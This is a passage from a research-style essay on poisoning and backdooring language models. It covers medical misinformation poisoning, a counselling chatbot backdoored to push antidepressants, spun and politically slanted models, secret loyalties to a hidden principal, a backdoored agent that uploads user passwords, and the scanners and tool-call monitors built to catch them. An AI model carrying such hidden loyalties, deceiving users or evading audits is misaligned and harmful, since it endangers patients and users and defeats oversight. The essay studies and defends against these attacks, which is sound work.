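A patient is usually less likely to spot a wrong answer than a programmer, who can at least run the code. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues examined what happens when false medical articles get into a model's training data. According to the technology news site TechSpot, they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation about them. They replaced some of the text in the Pile, a public training dataset, with these articles and trained models on the result. The attack needs no special phrase, because asking about the medical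 topic brings out the false answer.

The researchers first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one field with misinformation. The models gave more false answers on the chosen topics and more harmful answers on other medical subjects. When the researchers reduced the misinformation to 0.001% of the training tokens, more than 7% of the answers still contained incorrect information, according to TechSpot. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a 2025 review, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful completions at the same level. The increase is a better measure of the misinformation's effect, since some of the 7% may be mistakes that a clean model would also make.

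The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks. Neither changing the prompt nor further training on instructions repaired them. Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, would take 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100 to write.

That estimate assumes that the attack's success depends on the share of text that is poisoned. Souly and colleagues found that the absolute number of poisoned documents mattered more, which would make the attack even cheaper. But the behaviour they planted did not have to compete with anything else in the data, whereas false medical articles compete with true ones. The Pile contains over 14 million references to the 60 topics. The articles would also have to survive web crawling and filtering. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*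 (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) has since presented a way to estimate this.

Alber and colleagues also built a check that picks out the medical terms in a model's answers and compares the stated relationships between them with a knowledge graph, a database of established links such as which drug treats which disease. NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, reports that the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. According to the 2025 review, 81.3% of the passages the check flagged were harmful.

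The second figure depends on how common harmful passages were in the test. If half the passages were harmful, the check wrongly flagged about 21% of the sound ones. At that rate, in a hospital where one answer in 500 was harmful, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. A graph of general facts would also miss advice that is wrong only for a particular patient, such as a normal dose for someone with failing kidneys.

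### Clinical and counselling systems

An attacker with access to the model can be more selective. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) describes inserting chosen false facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights. The researchers tested this on 1,025 examples, and the model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o, a commercial model, on poisoned medical examples, again with little change in benchmark scores. An earlier version of that study, *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, found that models recommended dangerous drug combinations more often and vaccines less often as the share of poisoned examples rose.

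Other attacks target software that advises medical staff. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents BadCLM, a backdoor in models that read clinical notes to predict whether a patient will die. The attack succeeded 90% of the time. A false low-risk prediction could lead a doctor to treat a dying patient as stable, though the doctor has other evidence.

People who talk to a counselling chatbot at home may have nobody else to consult. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (Xia, Shang and Zhang, 2026) considers an attack by two people who help to produce training conversations. One plays the client and the other the counsellor, so together they can write whatever they like on both sides. The trigger is an ordinary expression of despair, so users in the worst state are the most likely to set it off. The chatbot then recommends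 a specific antidepressant.

In one study, researchers trained two open-weight models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on two sets of Chinese counselling conversations. With 500 poisoned conversations in the training data, the models named an antidepressant in 82% to 92% of tests that included the trigger, while clean models never did. The poisoned replies made up less than 0.6% of all exchanges in the data. Scores for empathy and counselling skill stayed about the same, and the backdoor activated on at most 0.5% of ordinary inputs.

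In a slower version of the attack, the chatbot first offers comfort, then raises the idea of treatment, and names a drug only in its third reply. It completed all three steps in 57% to 66% of tests. A third version runs for 15 replies, with a language model playing the client. At the highest poisoning dose, 75% to 93% of the replies steered the client towards treatment. That measure counts any suggestion to see a professional, which a good counsellor might also make, so the figures overstate the harm. When Xia and colleagues gave clean models the same conversations, the poisoned models steered clients towards treatment more often in all 20 comparisons, but the gap ranged from 0.5 to 49.6 percentage points.

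Gradual persuasion might work on people who would reject a sudden recommendation. The experiments can't show this, because they measured what the chatbot recommended, not whether anyone took the drug. Where antidepressants need a prescription, a doctor would also have to agree to prescribe them.

### From a false answer to a wrong decision

People often use a model's knowledge indirectly, for example by asking for a treatment plan that depends on knowing a safe dose. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether a falsehood learned in training carries over to decisions that depend on it. They trained eight models on false statements, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time.

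The researchers then had a simple program pick a country's capital from eight cards, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions about groups of cities. The program chose the false capital just 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than when it relied on models trained on true statements. The increase was small partly because the program could correct for any single wrong answer. But overall accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because a mixture of true and false answers often led the program to a third city.

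A correct answer didn't guarantee a correct decision either. In one set of three runs, Tian and Rizoiu retrained the poisoned models on the truth until they preferred the right capital at least 96.4% of the time. The program still picked the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than guessing. With clean models given the same retraining, it picked the right card in 88.4% of games.

The researchers also trained a model on Facebook posts that falsely claimed there had been more than 180 arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Fifteen of the model's 36 answers included a claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with one of 36 after neutral training. Only seven of those 15 gave the false number from the posts, so a check for that number would have missed the other eight.

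Tian and Rizoiu's results come from a game about capitals, not a medical setting, but they are a warning for a hospital that tests its chatbot by asking for maximum doses. The chatbot could answer correctly and still produce unsafe treatment plans, and a wrong answer wouldn't show how many of its plans are wrong. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, recommend testing models on complex cases and local examples because poisoned models can pass exam-style questions. They expect manipulated logic to be easier to detect when a model has to work through a diagnosis. Tian and Rizoiu's results give some support for testing decisions directly, though neither paper shows that such tests would reveal a backdoor with a rare trigger.

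### Which link changes the loss most

Nobody has measured the whole chain for a single attack, so the following numbers are invented. In the earlier hospital example (a trigger in one of every 500 conversations and a 95% success rate), 190 patients got bad advice over 100,000 conversations. Suppose the advice is a dangerous dose, 40% of them follow it without asking anyone, and 5% of those suffer serious harm:

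$$100{,}000 \times 0.002 \times 0.95 \times 0.4 \times 0.05 = 3.8.$$

Each row of the table changes one number and keeps the rest.

| Change (all numbers invented) | Patients seriously harmed |
|---|---|
| None | 3.8 |
| The payload succeeds every time | 4.0 |
| The payload succeeds half the time | 2.0 |
| The trigger is a whole class of drugs, which comes up in one of every 50 conversations | 38 |
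| The false dose seriously harms 25% of those who take it | 19 |
| A pharmacist checks advice about doses, and only 4% of patients follow the false dose | 0.4 |

Because these factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the loss, but some can change much more than others. Researchers most often report the attack success rate, but once it is near 95%, an attacker gains almost nothing by improving it. A more common trigger or a more dangerous payload can increase the harm many times over.

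The attacker chooses the trigger and the payload, and the hospital doesn't know what they are. But the hospital can reduce the share of patients who act on unchecked advice without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. The attacker's choices also affect how likely the attack is to work, because a common trigger is easier to catch in testing and patients are more likely to question an absurd dose than a slightly high one.

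### Ordinary errors and chosen victims

Untampered models already give dangerous advice and write insecure code, so there is reason to doubt that tampering adds much. CrowdStrike's 19% figure came from prompts with no political words. Oh and colleagues cite a test that found vulnerabilities in about 40% of 1,689 programs written by GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant. In the invented example, a clean chatbot that gave a dangerous answer in 0.5% of conversations would do so 500 times, compared with 190 times for the backdoor.

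An attacker can also mislead a clean model by tampering with what it reads. In the tests in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (2026), models chose medical guidelines with missing warnings, deleted allergy information or wrong doses in 56% of 5,332 cases. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) argues that for medical tools that look up documents or act as agents, instructions hidden in those documents are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

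But ordinary errors aren't aimed at particular patients. In the example, every patient has a 0.5% chance of getting a dangerous answer from an ordinary error. The backdoor raises that chance to 95%, or 190 times higher, for patients who ask about a drug the attacker has chosen. Asking again also helps less with a backdoor. A clean model that makes a random mistake may well correct it on the second attempt, but if each attempt is independent, the backdoored model will give a dangerous answer both times in about 90% of cases.

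An attacker can also choose when the harmful behavior starts, for example by using a date as the trigger. With code, the attacker also knows which flaw to look for. Some of the unassisted developers in Oh and colleagues' study wrote a fixed encryption key into their programs, but an outsider would still have to discover that key. If a poisoned assistant had supplied the key, the attacker could have known it from the start.

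Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical coding agent that adds exploitable bugs only when it detects signs of American software, and adds so few that its error rate stays within the normal range for AI-written code. Comparing average error rates can therefore miss the harm, because an attacker can choose whose software contains the bugs without making the total unusual.

Ordinary errors are probably a greater danger than planted ones to a patient nobody is targeting. A pharmacist who checks every dose protects her from both, but spot checks help less against a backdoor. If the hospital's staff reviewed 1% of the 100,000 conversations, they could expect to see about five ordinary errors and two planted ones, with little to tell them apart.

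## Covert persuasion and hidden loyalty

A slanted answer may contain nothing false, so it is harder to catch than a wrong dose, which a pharmacist can check against a reference book. Suppose a patient asks the hospital's chatbot what might help her sore knees. The model names exercise, painkillers and a supplement, and describes all three accurately, but it puts the supplement first and describes it most warmly because the attacker sells it. If she buys the supplement, she loses money and perhaps some months of better treatment. An attacker can use the same method to favour a politician, a company or a government.

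### Model spinning

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, altered models that summarise news so that the summary turned positive, or hostile, whenever an article mentioned a chosen name. The attack works because an article has many acceptable summaries. Let $V(x)$ be the set of acceptable answers to an input $x$ and, as before, let $A(x)$ be the set of answers that serve the attacker. A backdoor that recommends a dangerous dose gives an answer outside $V(x)$. A spun model gives one that belongs to both sets:

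$$f'(x) \in A(x) \cap V(x) \ \text{ if } T(x) = 1.$$

The method is useless for tasks with a single right answer, such as reading a street sign, because any slanted answer would be wrong.

For a new politician or product, an attacker may have no slanted summaries to train on. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore connected the summariser to a second model that rates how positive a text is, and used those ratings to adjust the summariser's weights. If $x$ is an ordinary article and $x^*$ is the same article with the trigger name added, the training minimised

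$$\alpha L_{\text{task}}(x) + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{spin}}(x^*) + \tfrac{1}{c}\left[\alpha L_{\text{task}}(x^*) + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{opposite}}(x)\right].$$

The first two terms reward good summaries of ordinary articles and positive summaries of triggered ones. The bracketed terms, which carry less weight, keep the triggered summaries accurate and discourage slant in the ordinary ones. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between accuracy and slant.

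In the main test, 65.3% of the spun model's summaries were positive when the trigger was present, compared with 41.2% for the original model. Without the trigger, the spun model's figure was 40.3%. The standard score for overlap with human-written summaries fell only from 41.7 to 40.2. The slant also carried over to models that a victim later trained from a spun model or on its output.

Results varied with the material. On one large news collection, the share of positive summaries rose by only 2.5 percentage points. On patents, the spun model's share fell from 83.6% to 44.3% when the trigger was absent, probably because the last term in the formula had too strong an effect. An operator who compared the model with a clean one would have noticed the drop.

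### Slanting a chatbot

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, assume that the attacker builds the model and can poison any amount of the fine-tuning data. They tested Llama-2 chat models on abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. Some of their backdoors needed particular words in the question, but others were triggered by the topic itself, so anyone who asked about it would get a slanted answer.

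The strongest method was virtual prompt injection. The researchers asked GPT-4 questions about a topic and added an instruction to answer negatively. They then deleted the instruction and trained the Llama model on the questions and slanted answers, so that it answered as if the instruction were always there. In one version, each training answer began with an ordinary reply, followed by the slanted text.

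Another language model scored the answers from 0 (no negativity) to 1 (extreme negativity). The table gives averages for the 7-billion-parameter model across all three topics and four levels of poisoning, from 5% to 100% of the fine-tuning data. The general test is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. CROW and CleanGen are defences.

| Attack | Trigger | Negativity | Negativity after CROW | Negativity after CleanGen | General test | General test after CROW |
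|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.13 | – | – | 0.46 | – |
| Composite backdoor | Several words | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| EmbedX | Words | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Plain fine-tuning | Topic | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Training on preferred answers | Topic | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Virtual prompt injection | Topic | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
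| Virtual prompt injection, ordinary reply first | Topic | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

The strongest attack didn't lower the model's score on the general test, and it worked as well with 5% of the data poisoned as with all of it. The hostility scores are averages, not attack success rates. An average of 0.48 could mean that about half the answers were very hostile or that all of them were moderately hostile, and a reader would notice the first case more easily.

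CROW retrains the suspect model so that its internal signals change more smoothly from layer to layer. It removed most of the weaker slants but damaged general ability, and it sometimes made the strongest attack worse. When all the data about Biden was poisoned, negativity rose from 0.45 to 0.67 after retraining. CleanGen compares the suspect model's word choices with those of a clean model and replaces the suspicious ones. It brought the slant from every attack back to about the normal level without lowering test scores. But it needs enough memory for two models, and in these tests the clean one was the same Llama model before the tampering. If the original developer had slanted the model, the hospital would have no clean copy.

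None of the attacks made the model much more favourable to a topic. The lowest negativity score was 0.10, compared with 0.13 for the clean model. Das and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 was already so positive that it had little room to become more so, and they found that it was less inclined to produce the positive training answers than the negative ones. Their scale may also have hidden a change, because it measures only negativity and would hardly register a shift from balanced to glowing answers. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did produce positive slants in older and simpler models, so this result offers users little reassurance.

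### Whether slanted answers change minds

Both of these studies measured text, not its effect on readers. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested that effect on 3,160 registered American voters. For four weeks, participants used an ordinary chatbot on a service built for the study. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Everyone else kept the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

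Eight weeks of covert argument moved views by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.069), or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

One reason is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But the arguments also had little effect when they appeared. The estimated effect on people who received them because of the hidden instructions was 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded than the rest. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the chatbot argued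 openly. Users still rated the slanted chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

The slant in this experiment came from instructions rather than altered weights. Users would see no difference, but Velez and colleagues note that further training can make a model more persuasive than instructions alone. However, they chose a policy on which few people have firm views, and they would expect a smaller effect in a heated election.

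Their result is less reassuring when the user raises the subject. In a side experiment, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Views moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans divide a city's budget with help from a chatbot, without telling them that some of the chatbots were partisan. Republicans who used a liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by an average of 6.6 percentage points, and Democrats who used a conservative one cut education's share by 5.7. People who noticed the bias were no less affected.

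Fisher and colleagues measured these changes immediately, so they may not have lasted. But when a patient asks what to take for her knees, the attacker only needs to influence her until she buys the supplement. Although none of these studies tested a purchase or a medical choice, her situation looks more like the budget task than like eight weeks of passing remarks about basic income, because she raised the subject herself.

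### From a slant to a loyalty

A secret loyalty can go much further than the attacks described so far, which favour or disparage something the attacker chose in advance. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of a 2026 paper by Kwon and colleagues, defines a secret loyalty as an undisclosed disposition, intentionally given to a model, to advance the interests of a specific actor, called the principal.

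Kwon and colleagues describe these loyalties on two axes. Activation breadth ranges from responding only to a narrow trigger set by the attacker to constantly assessing whether the situation offers an opportunity. Action breadth ranges from one fixed action to any action the model selects as useful. The principal could be, for example, the company that makes the supplement.

| | Fixed action | Action selected to fit the situation |
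|---|---|---|
| **Narrow trigger** | Recommends the supplement to patients who mention sore knees | Uses any available means to win the company a contract, but only when the hospital's purchasing manager is logged in |
| **Any situation** | Works a favourable remark about the company into every conversation it can | Helps the company in any conversation, by whatever means seem useful and unlikely to attract attention |

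The top left cell is an ordinary backdoor. In the earlier notation, the attacker decides before training both when the backdoor fires, $T(x)$, and which outputs count as success, $A(x)$. In the bottom right cell, the attacker supplies only a goal, and the model has to work out the rest during use. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that the model must then be able to identify the principal, recognise what would benefit them and estimate the risk of discovery, none of which a backdoor needs. The harm to users could therefore take a different form each time. One patient might get a biased recommendation and another a misleading summary of a complaint against the company, with no common phrase or topic to connect the two.

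*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) demonstrates a limited form of hidden loyalty on a small scale, in open-weight models trained to encourage extreme acts that would favour one politician. Training a model to be loyal in every context and to choose its own actions would probably take much more poisoned data than the 250 documents that were enough to make models produce gibberish, but nobody has established how much.

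Removing suspicious text from the training data may not prevent even a simple bias. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which researchers told a model to love the United Kingdom and had it answer general questions. They removed every explicit reference to the country from the answers and fine-tuned other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on the rest. Those models also came to favour the United Kingdom. Naming a favourite country is very different from secretly working for its government, though, and it is not known whether such innocuous text could teach a model to do the latter.

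### The Pravda network and Grok

The Pravda network consists of about 150 Russian websites that have published millions of articles in a form suited to AI companies' web crawlers. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, warned about the network's effect on chatbots. But Banerjee notes that NewsGuard didn't publish the prompts it used to test them, so nobody could repeat the test. He cites a preliminary study in which only 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation. Almost all of the few references to Pravda sites came in response to narrow questions on subjects with little reliable coverage. The researchers called these gaps "data voids" and concluded that the chatbots probably found the articles through web search because there was little else to find.

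Banerjee has found no good evidence that the network's articles have entered training data and changed a model's behaviour, though this can't be ruled out because outsiders can seldom inspect the training data of commercial models. A false answer misleads the reader whether it comes from web search or the model's weights, but the remedy differs. An operator can block a website from search results in minutes, while a falsehood in the weights remains even when search is off. Asking the same questions without web access would help to show which source is responsible, though a false answer still wouldn't identify the documents it came from.

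The two cases involving Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, have less to do with poisoning. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the written instructions that an operator gives a model before a conversation starts. The case shows that someone with access to those instructions can slant a service with millions of users without changing the model's weights, so inspecting the weights would have revealed nothing. It is weak evidence about covert persuasion, because the claims were so out of place that people noticed them.

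In July 2025, Grok 4 turned out to be looking up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who made it. If so, it wasn't a secret loyalty, which has to be intentional. Consulting a person's views also falls well short of working for that person's interests. Still, users could have mistaken an answer shaped by Musk's opinions for the model's neutral assessment. The case also suggests that testers who find a model favouring its maker can't assume someone planted the preference.

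### How serious the threat is

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kwon and colleagues (2026) call for much more research. They argue that regulation, market pressure and public scrutiny can deal with loyalties a company admits to, but that secret ones are designed to escape such oversight and so need technical defences.

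Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes how a secret loyalty could lead to catastrophe. Once AI systems match human experts at AI research, a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to the models it helps build. Eventually all of a company's most capable systems might serve one person or state and help them seize power. In January 2026, Forethought believed this would require far more capable AI than existed then. It wants research to start early because defences take time to develop and some, such as a tamper-proof record of all training data, would also take time to build. It also suspects that leading AI companies can't reliably stop someone from replacing a widely used model with another after the safety tests, which would make poisoning unnecessary.

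Forethought also thought that, at that time, tests of a model's answers could probably catch a secret loyalty, whereas Kwon and colleagues write that experimental loyalties in open-weight models already evade such tests. The two claims may concern different kinds of loyalty. Testers have little to find when a loyalty is confined to rare situations, while Forethought worries most about a model that pursues its goal all the time.

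Velez and colleagues lend some support to Banerjee's view that broad ideological slant is easy to detect, noting that slanting many topics would give auditors more chances to notice. Auditors would still miss a slant on one topic that nobody thinks to test. For example, a list of political questions would probably include Biden and abortion, but not a knee supplement.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) also argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which an AI system acquires harmful goals that nobody intended. Banerjee gives five reasons, all of which depend on a person having created the loyalty. Defenders can copy that person's method and study the traces it leaves. They can monitor what staff ask AI systems to do, since an attacker will probably need an AI system's help. One attacker is unlikely to reach every AI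 company, so models from different companies can check each other. A company that catches an attacker can dismiss them and retrain the model with more confidence. Finally, testers can list the likely principals. Banerjee estimates that about 25 deserve high priority, mainly senior officials and AI executives, and that including every insider with access to training systems would add 500 to 2,000 more.

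Some of these advantages may not last. Banerjee says only that the first is possible, and he thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead of the others, leaving no equal to check its models. He still expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk within a few years. He thinks attackers can already train a loyalty into a model, or nearly can, and that models with secret loyalties will be able to do catastrophic harm once they can automate AI research. He is least sure whether models will be able to hide a loyalty. So he disagrees with Kwon and colleagues less than it first appears, since they too think the problem is easier when there is a specific principal to look for.

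All of them are mainly concerned with who might gain control of the most powerful systems. Banerjee writes that a backdoor that makes a model mildly prefer one politician isn't very dangerous, because it wouldn't change the world much. A chatbot that sells supplements wouldn't either, but it matters to the patients who buy them. The advantages he describes are also weaker for the hospital. A criminal who fine-tunes a small model at home leaves no instructions for an AI company to monitor, and nobody can list every business that might profit from medical advice. Comparing models from different companies would still help. If the hospital asked three unrelated models the question about sore knees and only its own favoured the supplement, it would have a reason to investigate.

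## Detecting a compromised model before and during use

The simplest way to look for a compromised model is to ask it many questions and read the answers. Suppose the hospital's staff try 3,000 questions picked at random from those that patients have asked, and none of the answers is harmful. If a share $p$ of such questions brought out a harmful answer, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent tests would be $(1-p)^n$. By convention, statisticians rule out values of $p$ that make this chance less than 5%. Setting it to exactly 5% gives

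$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 harmless answers, the staff can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%.

A rate just under 0.1% would still mean nearly 100 harmful answers in 100,000 conversations. The staff would need about three million harmless answers to lower the limit to one in a million.

The limit also applies only to questions like the ones tested. One version of the SilentCall agent, which uploads its user's passwords once the date reaches 2026, uploaded nothing in 1,000 requests with earlier dates. The rule of three puts its upload rate for such requests below 0.3%. Pallakonda and colleagues found that the same agent uploaded the passwords in 99.7% of requests with a 2026 date. Researchers have therefore tried to find the trigger inside the model or catch the payload as it happens.

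### Recovering a trigger from the model's own output

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner they built at Microsoft. It needs the model's files, but it doesn't need further training or knowledge of the trigger. It relies on models' tendency to memorise the poisoned examples used in fine-tuning.

A chat model normally receives a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the user's message. The scanner supplies only the text up to and including that marker. The model then writes a message itself, often a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. In models poisoned to give one fixed response, an average of 54% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model. In the model family the researchers examined most closely, the models also reproduced poisoned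 examples more accurately than clean ones.

Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins fragments that overlap. The strings from the largest group become the candidates.

Most candidates are harmless phrases, so the scanner has to rank them. It puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three things:

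- **Attention.** Attention weights control how much each token draws on earlier ones. Words normally draw on the phrase that opens a prompt. In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens drew on each other, but the words after the trigger drew on it very little.
- **Entropy.** This measures how unpredictable the next token is. If its possible values have probabilities $p_i$, the entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. Four equally likely tokens give 2 bits, while probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 0.24. A trigger that forces a fixed response makes the entropy collapse.
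- **Departure from the normal answer.** The scanner records what the model writes without the candidate, then checks how probable those words remain once the candidate is there.

It combines these into a score for each candidate $x$, averaged over the prompts:

$$L(x) = w_1 \cdot \text{attention} + w_2 \cdot \text{entropy} + w_3 \cdot \log(\text{probability of the normal answer}).$$

All three terms fall when a backdoor activates, so the scanner finishes by testing the ten lowest-scoring candidates on more prompts. It flags the model for fixed responses if a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions much more alike, and for insecure code if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with vulnerabilities.

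The scanner often doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to part of it. In the smallest model, any one of the trigger's five tokens activated the backdoor about half the time, though partial triggers worked less often in the Phi-4-mini models. In two Llama models, the scanner found a string that looked almost nothing like the trigger but activated the backdoor every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that substitute words could activate the backdoors it examined, and that the trigger's position in the prompt had little effect.

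### How well the scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves.

| Payload | Model | Backdoored models | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed response | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed response | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 10 |
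| Fixed response | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed response | Two models from Hugging Face (7 and 13 billion) | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 3 | 2 |

In all, the scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with a fixed response and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 21%, a test of 13 clean models would produce no false alarms about one time in 20. If a site like Hugging Face scanned 10,000 clean models, even a 1% rate would lead it to wrongly accuse the publishers of 100 of them.

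The five misses among the fixed-response models were clear, because none of the candidates changed the model's behaviour. In two cases the trigger was not on the list of candidates. In the other three it was listed but ranked too low, and the top candidate was a piece of the payload. Someone reading the list might have recognised the hostile sentence the model was trained to repeat, but would be less likely to notice a sentence recommending a supplement.

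If the scanner catches 88% of backdoored models and rarely flags clean ones, a clean result makes a backdoor about eight times less likely. But this holds only for backdoors like the ones in the test. Payloads that vary are harder to find, because the model's output is less predictable even when the trigger is present. The researchers also weighted the three measurements differently for the two payloads and used a different final check for each. A hospital wouldn't know which payload to expect, and neither check was designed to detect a dangerous dose or a slanted recommendation.

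Triggers that consist of a topic are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor, a question about a book title that wouldn't have activated it. They used a single setting instead of the scanner's 510, so they did not test the full method. Still, the result suggests that the scanner might have trouble detecting a backdoor that responds to any question about dementia.

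Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors introduced by fine-tuning, so their results may not apply to those planted in pretraining data. They also warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore everything except the exact trigger. Microsoft says the scanner can't examine proprietary models that customers can access only over the internet, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

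*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a scanner that, in its first trial, correctly labelled three altered models as backdoored but also labelled all five clean models as suspicious. Qin, Hua and colleagues report in an Alignment Forum post that they could work backwards from a known payload to a trigger with a meaning, such as a particular year, for toy backdoors but not for more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* (ICML 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

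### Checking each tool call

A backdoored agent has to make a harmful tool call to do damage, and the operator can check every call without knowing the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks calls in two stages. First, a 66-million-parameter classifier labels each call as safe, warning or critical in about 4 milliseconds. A language model then processes the conversation that led to each critical call and checks whether the user's request justifies the call.

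The monitor was tested on 10,007 calls, of which 3,181 were SilentCall's hidden upload. The table shows how the choice of judge affected the results.

| Monitor | Hidden uploads caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 100% | 16.35% | 0.004 seconds |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 0.66 seconds |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 0.52 seconds |
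| With gpt-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1.99 seconds |

Pallakonda and colleagues recommend the version with Qwen3.5-2B, which an operator can run without sending conversations to another company. The smallest judge let through two uploads that the classifier had flagged. In both conversations, the user had been asking about passwords for the same kind of cloud storage, so the upload looked like part of the task.

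The 100% figure shows only that the monitor consistently detects one payload, because all 3,181 uploads were the same command in different conversations. If they had been independent examples of different attacks, the rule of three would put the share of missed attacks below 0.1%. An attacker could choose a call that looks more ordinary, such as the disguised searches that Back-Reveal uses to send out a user's details.

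A false-alarm rate of 1.73% also means a lot of work for a large operator. If its agents make 100,000 legitimate calls a day, the monitor will flag about 1,730 of them. Suppose there are also ten malicious calls and the monitor catches them all. The chance that an alarm is real is then

$$\frac{10}{10 + 1{,}730} \approx 0.6\%.$$

At one minute per alarm, staff would need 29 hours to check each day's alarms. Blocking every flagged call would instead interrupt legitimate work 1,730 times a day. But the hospital's programmer, whose coding agent might make 200 calls a day, would see only three or four false alarms. He could check those himself, and he would know best which calls he had asked for.

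The rate could be higher or lower in practice, because the legitimate calls came from software conversations that language models had written. The classifier's 1,116 false alarms came from 544 different commands, so an operator could save time by approving common ones in advance. The operator would have to approve each exact command, since permission for all uploads would let the payload through.

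A monitor that checks tool calls cannot protect a patient from bad advice, because a chatbot that only writes text makes no tool calls.

### Three tests before deployment

Pallakonda and colleagues also tried to detect SilentCall before anyone used it. One method raises the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. If the model gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

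$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

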